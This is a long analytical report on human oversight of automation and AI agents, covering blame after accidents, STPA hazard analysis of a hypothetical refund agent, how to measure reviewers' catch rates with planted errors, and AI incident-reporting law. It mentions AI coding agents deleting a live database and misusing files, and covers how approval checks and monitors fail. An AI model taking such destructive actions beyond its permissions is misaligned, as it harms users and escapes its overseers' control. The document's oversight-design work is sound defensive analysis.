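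The objection about the valve is the most serious, because a crew with more computer support might well handle a plant fault better and still be in trouble if the support gave wrong instructions. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore did not refute the prediction, but they were right that experiments on students are weak evidence about licensed crews. Wickens and colleagues agree that the question remains open for complex work. Medical trials show that professionals can perform better with good advice and worse with bad advice, but most trials compared one system with none, not several degrees of automation.

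Real accidents suggest that the total amount of automation may be the wrong thing to measure. In a 2025 study whose findings Woods lists, Rayo and colleagues re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents, tracing how mismatches developed between what the crew was doing, what the automation was doing and what the situation required. In some events, one automated system hid the misbehaviour of another, or compensated for it until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Safeguards could also miss a problem or raise a false alarm that prompted the wrong response.

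Rayo and colleagues also found that hidden connections can make backup systems fail together. On the MAX, for example, another warning that used the same faulty sensor would not have given the pilots independent information. In the re-analysis, crews played a central part in resolving such problems by changing which automated systems were active. The re-analysis covers only abnormal events, so it describes what can go wrong but not how often.

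### Who gets the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for an accident tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation for working properly.

Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main examples. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error. The operators had shut off emergency pumps, but they had no instrument that directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generators, and the tank they used to infer it misled them.

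Elish also discusses Air France 447. For certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So if an accident results from the handover, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is Elish's counterexample. The manufacturer took most of the blame. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries.

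Operators sometimes deserve blame, so Elish's argument needs a test, and one test is whether the operator had enough information and time to prevent the harm. The Patriot case fits the argument well by that standard, because an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting missiles that struck within seconds. Amazon's explanation, "user error, not AI error", may fit too, if the engineer had not chosen the access settings that Kiro used.

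Asiana 214 fits the pattern only partly. The NTSB named crew errors as the probable cause, but the pilots could see their speed and had time to add power, so they had real control over the outcome.

The Ford driver in Philadelphia was drunk, speeding and plainly at fault, but her conduct does not excuse the flaws in Ford's driver monitoring. Prosecutors can charge her while Ford corrects the system, since neither step replaces the other.

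Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, and the Uber crash in Tempe supports this. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, the NTSB's preliminary report described failures in the company's software. The operator had also failed to watch the road, so the early account was incomplete but not entirely wrong.

Other cases did not fit the pattern. In 2026 a French appeal court held Airbus and Air France entirely responsible for the crash of flight 447, although both companies have appealed. After the MAX crashes, Congress changed the certification rules. In the Waymo case, attention fell on the company, and the remote assistant remains anonymous. At PocketOS, many people blamed the coding agent, which drew attention away from a token with too much access and an API with no delay. People can therefore blame an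 AI agent for a failure that is partly the fault of those who set up the system around it.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, rejects the idea that AI is so new that safety researchers must start from scratch. It argues that disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger had organisational causes that also exist in the technology industry, including constant time pressure and a reluctance to report bad news.

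Boeing argued to regulators that a system like the 737 MAX's MCAS had already worked well on the KC-46, a military tanker aircraft, but the MAX version had key differences. A company could make the same mistake by citing a model's good record in one product as evidence that it is safe in another with wider permissions or different users.

Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that Bainbridge's warnings also apply to AI, because people still lose skills and awareness when they supervise a machine, however it was built. Endsley also wrote that AI was not very intelligent and coped badly with new situations. Much of that claim no longer holds for later systems, but greater ability does not solve the supervision problem. On Endsley's account, more reliable automation leaves people less prepared to take over.

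The remedies may be harder to apply to ordinary users. Airlines can send pilots back to a simulator, but nobody can require everyone who uses a coding agent or a hands-free car to retrain. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on supervising automation mostly concerned trained operators of machines with fixed functions. Ordinary users may also misjudge their own attention. In a survey that Endsley cites, 46% of Tesla drivers thought Autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45% reported increased complacency. Trained pilots and doctors also miss errors, so the warning about attention probably applies at least as strongly to the public.

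Engineers can list the modes of a Boeing 777's autothrottle and test each one, but they cannot list every request a person might make of an AI agent or every way the agent might interpret it. A clear display of the current mode could have helped the Asiana pilots. PocketOS would have needed something else, such as a plain statement that the agent had access to the live database.

AI products also change more often than certified aircraft. Waymo installed its school bus fix in under two weeks, while the MAX stayed grounded for about 20 months. Endsley warns that a user's understanding of an AI system can become outdated as the system learns. Many AI products change through new releases instead of learning continuously, but a new release can also make a user's understanding outdated.

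### Accidents that did not happen

Seven of the eight cases became known because something went wrong. Medical AI is the exception, since most of its evidence comes from experiments and trials that counted successes as well as failures. Investigators look into aircraft crashes, but usually not into cases where a pilot corrects a mistake or automatic braking stops a car in time.

Selecting only accidents can make both people and machines look worse than they are. Suppose automation makes 10,000 dangerous errors and operators catch all but ten. The accident files will contain ten cases, all of them operator failures. Someone who read only those files might conclude that human supervision is useless, although operators caught 99.9% of the errors. Similarly, if automation prevents 100 crashes and causes ten, only the ten will appear in the files.

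Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding or working with the automation. We cannot tell from that number whether automation made flying more dangerous, because it does not include the accidents that automation prevented. Elish criticises how people assign blame but accepts that highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer overall.

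Investigators can recover some of the missing evidence by studying similar events that ended safely. After Air France 447 crashed, the BEA examined 13 such events from earlier flights. If it had studied only the crash, the failure to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed might have looked like one crew's mistake.

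## Before release: testing the person and the AI system together

A company can test an AI system thoroughly and still not know whether the person supervising it will catch its mistakes. Boeing tested MCAS in simulators, but its safety case relied on assumptions about pilots' reactions that the tests did not check. STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, helps designers find such assumptions while the design is still easy to change. Designers can then test these assumptions by planting errors in a trial.

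In this hypothetical example, an online shop that sells goods and a monthly subscription plans to let an AI agent handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message and the order records, works out what the shop owes and prepares the payment. A human reviewer reads the agent's summary and approves or rejects the refund. The shop expects 10,000 refunds a month.

### A hazard analysis of the refund agent

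An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to avoid. For the shop, these are:

- L1: the shop pays money it does not owe
- L2: a customer does not receive money the shop owes
- L3: a customer's private details reach someone else.

The analyst then lists hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The shop has three: a refund goes to the wrong person or is for the wrong amount (H1), a valid claim stays unpaid (H2), and a message to one customer contains another's details (H3). An analyst who starts instead with possible causes of a hazard, such as "the agent misreads an email", can easily overlook other causes.

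The next step is to draw the control structure. In this table, each controller has authority over those below it.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the refund policy and spending limits | Monthly totals and complaints |
| Reviewer | Approves or rejects each refund | The agent's summary |
| Agent | Issues refunds and monthly credits, sends messages | Order records, customers' messages, payment confirmations |
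| Payment system | Transfers money | Confirmations from the bank |

The table already shows two flaws. The reviewer's only information about a refund comes from the agent, whose work the reviewer is supposed to check. Complaints go to the managers, so a reviewer who approves a bad refund may never find out.

The analyst now takes each command and looks for ways it could be unsafe, using the four kinds of unsafe control action, and then asks what could cause each one. These are some results for the agent:

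| Kind | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent refuses a refund to a customer who returned the goods (H2). | The courier did not scan the parcel. | The agent must pass a case to a person if the customer disputes the records. |
| Given when harmful | The agent sends a refund to an account that is not the buyer's (H1). | A thief using the buyer's email asks for payment to a "new card". | The payment system must refuse refunds to any account except the one that paid. |
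| Wrongly timed or ordered | The agent issues a second refund before the first appears in the records (H1). | The bank confirms late and the customer writes again. | The payment system must hold further refunds on an order until the bank has confirmed the last one. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A monthly credit for a faulty service continues after the repair (H1). | Nobody updates the fault record. | Every credit must have an end date. |

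Three of the four requirements apply to the payment system or the credit itself, so software can enforce them whatever text the agent generates.

The reviewer is a controller too. One unsafe action would be to approve a refund ten times too large. Simply reversing this gives the rule "the reviewer must not approve refunds that are too large", which is correct but does nothing to help the reviewer. Asking why the reviewer might approve one exposes what the design takes for granted:

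| Assumption about the reviewer | Why it may be false | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| They can tell that an amount is wrong. | They see only the agent's summary. | The screen must show the price paid and earlier refunds, taken directly from the shop's records. |
| They have time to check. | One full-time reviewer, working 160 hours a month, has under a minute per refund. | Managers must limit the number of cases per hour. |
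| They stay attentive. | Nearly every refund is correct. | The shop must measure how many errors they catch late in a shift. |
| They feel free to reject. | Managers reward speed. | Time spent on a rejected refund must not count against them. |

In STPA, which Leveson and Thomas call a worst-case method, an analyst must list an unsafe action even if a safeguard should catch it. For example, "the agent sends a refund to the wrong account" stays on the list even though a reviewer is there to stop it. Under this rule, Boeing could not have dismissed an unwanted MCAS activation by assuming that pilots would correct it.

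Analysts can add questions to STPA about how the AI's output affects the person. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest asking whether the same input always gives the same answer, and whether a small change in the input greatly changes it. In their invented example, an AI recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. Its recommendations are hard to understand, so the controllers may start ignoring them or follow them anyway. A refund reviewer could react either way to an agent that proposes £20 and then £45 for the same complaint.

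### What STPA finds and what it costs

Independent evidence gives some support to Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more than older methods, but not to their claim that it costs less. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each: STPA, fault trees, or failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts with the ways each component could fail.

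| Method | Share of safety requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement once for each method that found it. The column therefore shows which method produced the longest lists, not how many requirements the others missed. The second column is better evidence that STPA covers more, although its lead over FMEA is small. STPA also took the longest, and beginners might need even more time without the two-hour limit on each session.

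Other comparisons have reached different conclusions. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system that an earlier study had analysed with STPA, and found that the two methods gave similar results. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, the kind of assessment in which Boeing rated MCAS "major". STPA is a reasonable choice for a system in which software and people share control, but a company should not assume that it will find every hazard.

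The work grows quickly with the size of the system. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that could cause them. The refund system has about eight commands, so at the same ratio it would produce about 32 unsafe control actions and 128 scenarios.

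Language models can do some of this work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at going through the checklist of unsafe actions systematically while engineers review the results. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools of this kind and identified new hazards, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, or a report that goes out with known errors. Engineers who skim a long list of plausible hazards are also in much the same position as the refund reviewer.

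### What a human check achieves

If a share d of N actions is dangerous and reviewers catch a share c of the dangerous ones, N × d × (1 − c) dangerous actions get through.

The number of dangerous refunds that get through depends heavily on the share that reviewers catch, which designers often guess. The shop handles 10,000 refunds a month. If 0.1% are dangerous, a designer who assumes that reviewers catch 90% of those ten will expect one to get through. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, the share of planted commands that testers refused in Anthropic's coding study, eight or nine will get through. Refund reviewers may do better or worse than those testers.

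On the same figures, the reviewer works 160 hours a month, or about 18 hours for each dangerous refund caught if c is 90% and about 118 hours if c is 13.6%. At £20 an hour, each catch costs roughly £360 at the higher rate and £2,400 at the lower. If a typical bad refund loses the shop £100, checking every refund costs more than it saves in either case. A check on commands that could erase a company's database might be worthwhile even at the lower catch rate.

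False alarms also harm customers. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of the valid refunds, about 100 customers a month have to wait for money the shop owes them.

The shop also has to estimate d, by having experts examine a random sample of the agent's proposals. The sample has to be large if errors are rare. Even if the experts find no dangerous refunds among 3,000 proposals, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%.

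### How to measure the catch rate

The catch rate depends on the reviewer, the agent's summaries, the screen and the workload, so the test should include all of them. The test also needs planted errors, because real ones are too rare. If one refund in 1,000 is dangerous, the shop would have to watch 100,000 refunds to see about 100 dangerous ones.

The hazard analysis shows which errors to plant, such as duplicate payments and refunds to the wrong account. Each planted error should come with a summary as fluent as those the agent writes for correct refunds, because an odd message would make the error too easy to spot. The payment system must block the planted refunds even if the reviewer approves them.

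Reviewers who encounter an error every few minutes will look harder than they would at work, so the shop should plant few errors per session and test over many sessions. In an online game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players caught about two-thirds of the threats, roughly five times the share caught in Anthropic's study. The commands and participants differed, but people playing a game about threats probably also look for them more carefully.

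The game also shows that test cases need a clear right answer. Players disagreed most about a command to display a settings file, which 45.9% approved. The command is risky only if the developer keeps passwords in that file, and players could not tell whether this was the case. If experienced reviewers disagree about a planted refund, the screen may be missing information they need.

Sessions should last as long as real shifts, and the shop should repeat the test after some weeks, because reviewers may also change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked how often people approved AI agents' code as they reviewed more of it. Among people who had reviewed code from at least two agents, approval rates rose by about nine or ten percentage points, whichever agent had written the code. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the code may have improved. Testers cannot tell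 which from approval records alone, but they can find out by planting errors, because they then know which items reviewers should have rejected.

The participants should be the people who will do the job, or others with similar experience. A reputation for careful work is a poor substitute for testing them on the task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not significantly less likely to approve its actions without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions this way. These findings rely on self-reports, but they suggest that people may check an agent's actions less closely when they delegate more to it.

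A test must count false alarms as well as catches. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers on dangerous tasks and on harmless "twins" of the same tasks. One of them, TS-Guard, blocked 38.9% of all commands, but it blocked the command that caused the harm in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked the harmless twins equally often. The shop could pair each planted refund with a similar-looking valid one to find out whether reviewers can tell them apart.

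A reviewer can also catch more errors simply by rejecting more refunds. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore recommend a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of valid cases rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Someone who catches 50% of errors while rejecting 5% of valid cases has a d′ of about 1.64. With the same ability, they could catch 79% of errors by rejecting 20% of valid cases. The shop would then hold up about 2,000 valid refunds a month instead of 500.

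Gan and Gan also suggest testing people with and without the automated tool, and scoring the tool alone on the same cases. If people using the tool do worse than the separate scores predict, they may be deferring to it, or they and the tool may be relying on some of the same evidence.

A small test can give a misleading catch rate. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. At those rates, reviewers would miss between about 0.3 and three of the shop's ten dangerous refunds each month.

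### Design choices and their costs

If the catch rate is too low, telling reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to help much. The shop has better options, but each has a drawback.

| Choice | In the refund system | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer but weightier approvals | The reviewer sees only the 500 largest or most unusual refunds. | Smaller errors go through unseen. |
| Reversible actions | The shop can cancel a refund for 24 hours before the money leaves. | Honest customers wait a day. |
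| Narrow permissions | The agent can refund only the account that paid, up to the price paid. | Customers who have closed that account need help from a person. |
| Visible system state | The screen shows where the money will go and what the shop has already refunded. | Engineers must build and maintain the display. |
| Practice without automation | Reviewers work out some refunds themselves each week. | The work takes longer. |
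| No human step | Automated checks alone approve small refunds. | No reviewer is there to notice a new kind of error. |

With 500 cases instead of 10,000, the reviewer has about 19 minutes for each. A thief could learn the threshold and ask for many small refunds, so the shop would also need a limit on the total per customer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic mode goes back to asking the user for approval after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user therefore sees prompts mainly when something unusual is happening.

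Reversible actions help only if someone undoes the mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. It proposes moving safeguards into the file system so that users have fewer actions to approve. *Shall We Approve?* includes results for YoloFS, a system in which agents can reverse their changes. The agent reversed something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and three of those runs ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The shop should therefore decide who will look for bad refunds during the 24-hour delay.

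Narrow permissions prevent errors without relying on anyone to notice them, but they take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls a sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability. People also remove limits that get in their way. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The shop's managers should control the agent's limits, so that a reviewer with a long queue cannot relax them.

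A better display can make errors easier to see. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presents 14 design rules drawn from 120 articles and revised after two groups of practitioners had tried them. One rule is to show data in context. A marathon runner's resting heart rate can set off a hospital alarm, but a nurse who can see the patient's usual rate will know that it is normal for them. A mistaken £300 refund is easier to notice if the display also shows that the customer paid £30. The practitioners' feedback shows whether designers can use the rules, but not how many more errors people catch as a result.

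Practice matters most when people must take over from an automated check that fails. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with the most informative automated check detects 99.3% of errors while the check works, compared with 86.8% for one with the least informative check. But the better check makes practice seem less worthwhile, so the organisation using it stops paying for practice. When the check fails, its people initially detect only 21.5% of errors, while those in the organisation with the least informative check detect 75%. These figures are simulated, not measured, but they show how a sensible saving on practice can leave people unprepared for a failure.

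Training reviewers after the failure comes too late to help with their first decisions. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes effect in the fourth month. To still have the required skill after three months of decline, they must start with about 1.37 times that level (1 ÷ 0.9³). Some regulators therefore require regular practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days. The refund shop has an easier option because it can pause refunds until the check works again, but a hospital or an air traffic control centre often cannot wait.

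Anthropic's figures also suggest when to remove the human step. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers refused only six of those 116. If the shop's reviewers and automated check performed the same way, having people review every refund as well would catch one more dangerous refund about every 18 months, and each one caught would take about 2,800 hours of work. The reviewer would do more good investigating unusual cases. But the test used clearly dangerous commands of known kinds, and people might help more with errors that nobody had thought to plant.

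*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose performance when the AI was better than the person and gain when it was not. A combination can do worse than the AI alone and still beat the person alone, so the review does not show that AI makes people worse. But a company should compare the person, the AI and the two together before assuming that a human reviewer improves the result.

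### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or decide who receives welfare benefits. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

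Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Critics argue that companies can meet duties like these only on paper. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a company mentions a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing what difference the person makes. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Dobbe cites a similar warning that oversight can become a rubber stamp, leaving front-line staff to take the blame for failures they could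 hardly control.

The wording on automation bias is open to this criticism, because people can be aware of the bias and still show it. Doctors in the Pakistani trial who received flawed advice scored lower despite their training. A company could add a slide on automation bias to its training course without improving anyone's decisions. Gan and Gan also point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should keep their skills when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify them.

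Regulators could still cite the word "effectively" when asking a company for its reviewers' catch rate, and for the workload and planted errors it used to measure that rate. The Act does not specify such a test, but a company whose reviewers approve most of the clearly dangerous actions they see would struggle to argue that its oversight is effective.

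## After release: recording, reporting and investigating

Before release, the refund shop measures how often its reviewers catch the agent's errors, using one version of the agent and the claims customers are making at the time. The catch rate can later fall without anyone noticing if the supplier updates the model or thieves learn what reviewers overlook.

In several of the eight cases, people had encountered the problem before it caused serious harm. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings before Air France 447, a Lion Air crew had struggled with MCAS the evening before the first crash, and a Railway customer had deleted a live volume 11 days before PocketOS lost its database. Either the reports left out something important, or the people who received them made too few changes.

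### Noticing that use has drifted from the design

In a staged release, a company first gives a new version to a small share of users. Suppose the shop lets a new agent handle 5% of refunds, or 500 a month, and has an expert recheck each one. The number of refunds the expert must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error is roughly three divided by the error rate. If the agent gets one refund in 100 wrong, the expert must check about 300, which takes 18 days. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the expert must check about 3,000, which takes six months. A small first stage limits the damage from errors, but it reveals only the common ones if it is also short.

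Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a refund to a stranger that the reviewer stops. A reviewer who rejects the payment without reporting it protects one customer, but the engineers don't find out about the error. The shop should therefore make near misses quick to report and not hold them against the reviewer. A rise in reports is hard to interpret, because it may mean more errors or more willingness to report them.

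AI companies have similar channels. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab where employees report worrying model behaviour on an internal chat platform, and staff decide how thoroughly to investigate. The lab can then undo the consequences, add a safeguard, change the model's training or inform the public. The lab said nobody had evaluated whether its investigations would catch a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions.

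Approval and override rates are easy to collect, but a rise in approvals or a fall in overrides could mean either that the agent has improved or that reviewers have become less careful. The shop therefore needs to keep planting errors after release to check whether reviewers catch them.

For example, suppose reviewers caught 80% of planted errors before release. The shop now plants 50 errors a month among its 10,000 real refunds. If reviewers miss 18 of the 50, the payment system stops accepting refunds from the agent. Staff then work out refunds themselves until managers have found the cause and the reviewers have passed a new test.

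If the catch rate is still 80%, chance alone will trigger a pause in about one month out of 160. If it has fallen to 60%, reviewers will trigger a pause in about three months out of four. A threshold of 16 misses would detect the same fall in nine months out of ten, but would cause a needless pause in about one month out of 30.

The shop should choose the threshold before release, when nobody has a running service to protect. Waymo had to decide whether to keep its cars on the road around school buses after the violations began, and it judged its own fixes sufficient.

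### What to record

Investigators need at least seven kinds of record to reconstruct an incident. The table lists each one with a question that public accounts of the Waymo, PocketOS and Amazon incidents leave open, although the companies may know the answer.

| Record | Question it could settle |
|---|---|
| Model and software version | Had the Waymo cars that passed school buses in November 2025 received the fix? |
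| Instructions | What did Amazon's engineer ask Kiro to do? |
| Inputs | How much of the bus's stop arms could the Waymo's cameras detect? |
| Actions | Did the PocketOS agent look up the volume before deleting it? |
| Permissions | Who had given Amazon's engineer such broad access? |
| What the person saw | What did the video show the remote assistant in Michigan? |
| Times | How long did the assistant take to answer? |

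*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also recommends giving investigators settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and a log of changes to each version. They can use the log to check whether a recent update introduced the problem.

Some of this evidence disappears quickly. An agent's temporary files may vanish when its session ends, while the supplier will probably keep the model for months. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes an "order of volatility" for deciding what investigators collect first. It also compares three parties investigating the same incident. The supplier can examine the model's internal workings, and the company using the model has partial access. An outside regulator is the most independent of the three but can have the least evidence, because it may only be able to send the model inputs and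 observe its outputs.

The shop's full logs would contain customers' messages and payment details, so the shop needs to restrict who can read the logs and decide when to delete them.

### What the Ford crash records lacked

No American regulation requires cars to record whether partial automation was on. Much of what investigators learned about the BlueCruise crashes came from data that Ford chose to record, and the NTSB found large gaps in those data.

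In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module did not record the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but police footage showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not determine why the recording failed. A separate stream of data to Ford ended five and a half minutes before impact. The record of the driver's glances survived only because the driver-monitoring camera had its own module. In Philadelphia, the BlueCruise module worked but saved only two seconds from before the crash, with images of 120 by 160 pixels.

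Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford had to get a special tool from the camera system's supplier. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month. NHTSA's reporting deadline starts when the company becomes aware of a crash, so a carmaker that finds out late can report late without breaking the rule. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether airbags had deployed. The Philadelphia car called 911 automatically, but the crash data it sent Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was active.

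Reporting also varies between carmakers. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine other carmakers each reported fewer than ten. Differences in how often people use the systems and how well they work may explain some of this gap, but so may differences in how carmakers learn of crashes. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars had transmitted, while Ford learned of at most two that way. Ranking carmakers by these counts could therefore penalise the company that was best at finding its own crashes.

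In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require automatic crash notices to manufacturers. The NTSB also wants new cars with partial automation to record whether the system was available, when it was on or would not start, what alerts it gave, and any faults.

### How aviation learns from accidents

In aviation, airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. An independent investigator can also criticise the regulator. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the NTSB examined assumptions about pilots that the FAA's guidance had supported.

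Aviation also has a confidential channel for events that never become accidents. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes. NASA, which has no power to punish them, removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. Because reporting is voluntary, investigators can use the reports to identify hazards but not to estimate how common they are.

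Investigators' conclusions are also largely kept out of decisions about legal liability. In the United States, the NTSB's reports can't be used in suits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to be guarded, and victims can still sue. The protection varies between countries. In France, for example, prosecutors brought Airbus and Air France to trial after the BEA had finished its work.

*Beyond Training* cites the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to apply both principles to AI by separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigators. Legal protection would help an engineer admit that they gave an agent too much access. But it should cover only the report, or a company could escape responsibility for its conduct by reporting first.

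### Who must report an AI incident

The main duties in late 2026 cover high-risk systems, the most powerful models, and products that already had safety regulators.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents. | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
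| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents. | The AI Office | Without undue delay |
| NHTSA standing order | Carmakers report certain crashes within 30 seconds of partial automation being on. | NHTSA | 5 days |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. | Food and Drug Administration | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent |
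| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents. | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a public safety agency if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's frontier AI law, from January 2027 | Large developers report safety incidents. | The state | 72 hours |

Under the EU Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The reporting deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, and it may send an incomplete report first.

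Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the amended law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps that general date. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define them to December 2027 or August 2028, so the article will probably have little effect before then. Systems already on the market by those dates mostly stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, so some may never come under it.

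Article 72 will also require providers of high-risk systems to monitor each system's performance throughout its life. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by September 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). With some exceptions, the AI Office will receive the incident reports when one company has built both the model and the product that uses it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

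After reporting, the provider investigates its own system. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil later analysis. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they found. Authorities can also investigate, but other companies may never learn what caused the incident.

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord six companies signed in September is voluntary. The accord has four layers of oversight, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*: internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. It names no government auditor and no common test method. An auditor can check whether a company's monitoring works,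 but explaining a particular accident is a different task.

Congress is considering stronger rules. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would require developers of designated models to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents, according to the *Gladewater Mirror*'s "Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence".

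A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and outside reviews. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that one of the bill's sponsors is rewriting it to widen incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place.

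These rules would miss much of what happened in the eight cases. Waymo's school bus violations caused no crash, so a crash-reporting rule would not have covered them. The frontier laws focus on catastrophic risks, and the loss of a car rental database is far less serious than that. Nobody appears to have had a legal duty to report the PocketOS deletion to an AI regulator.

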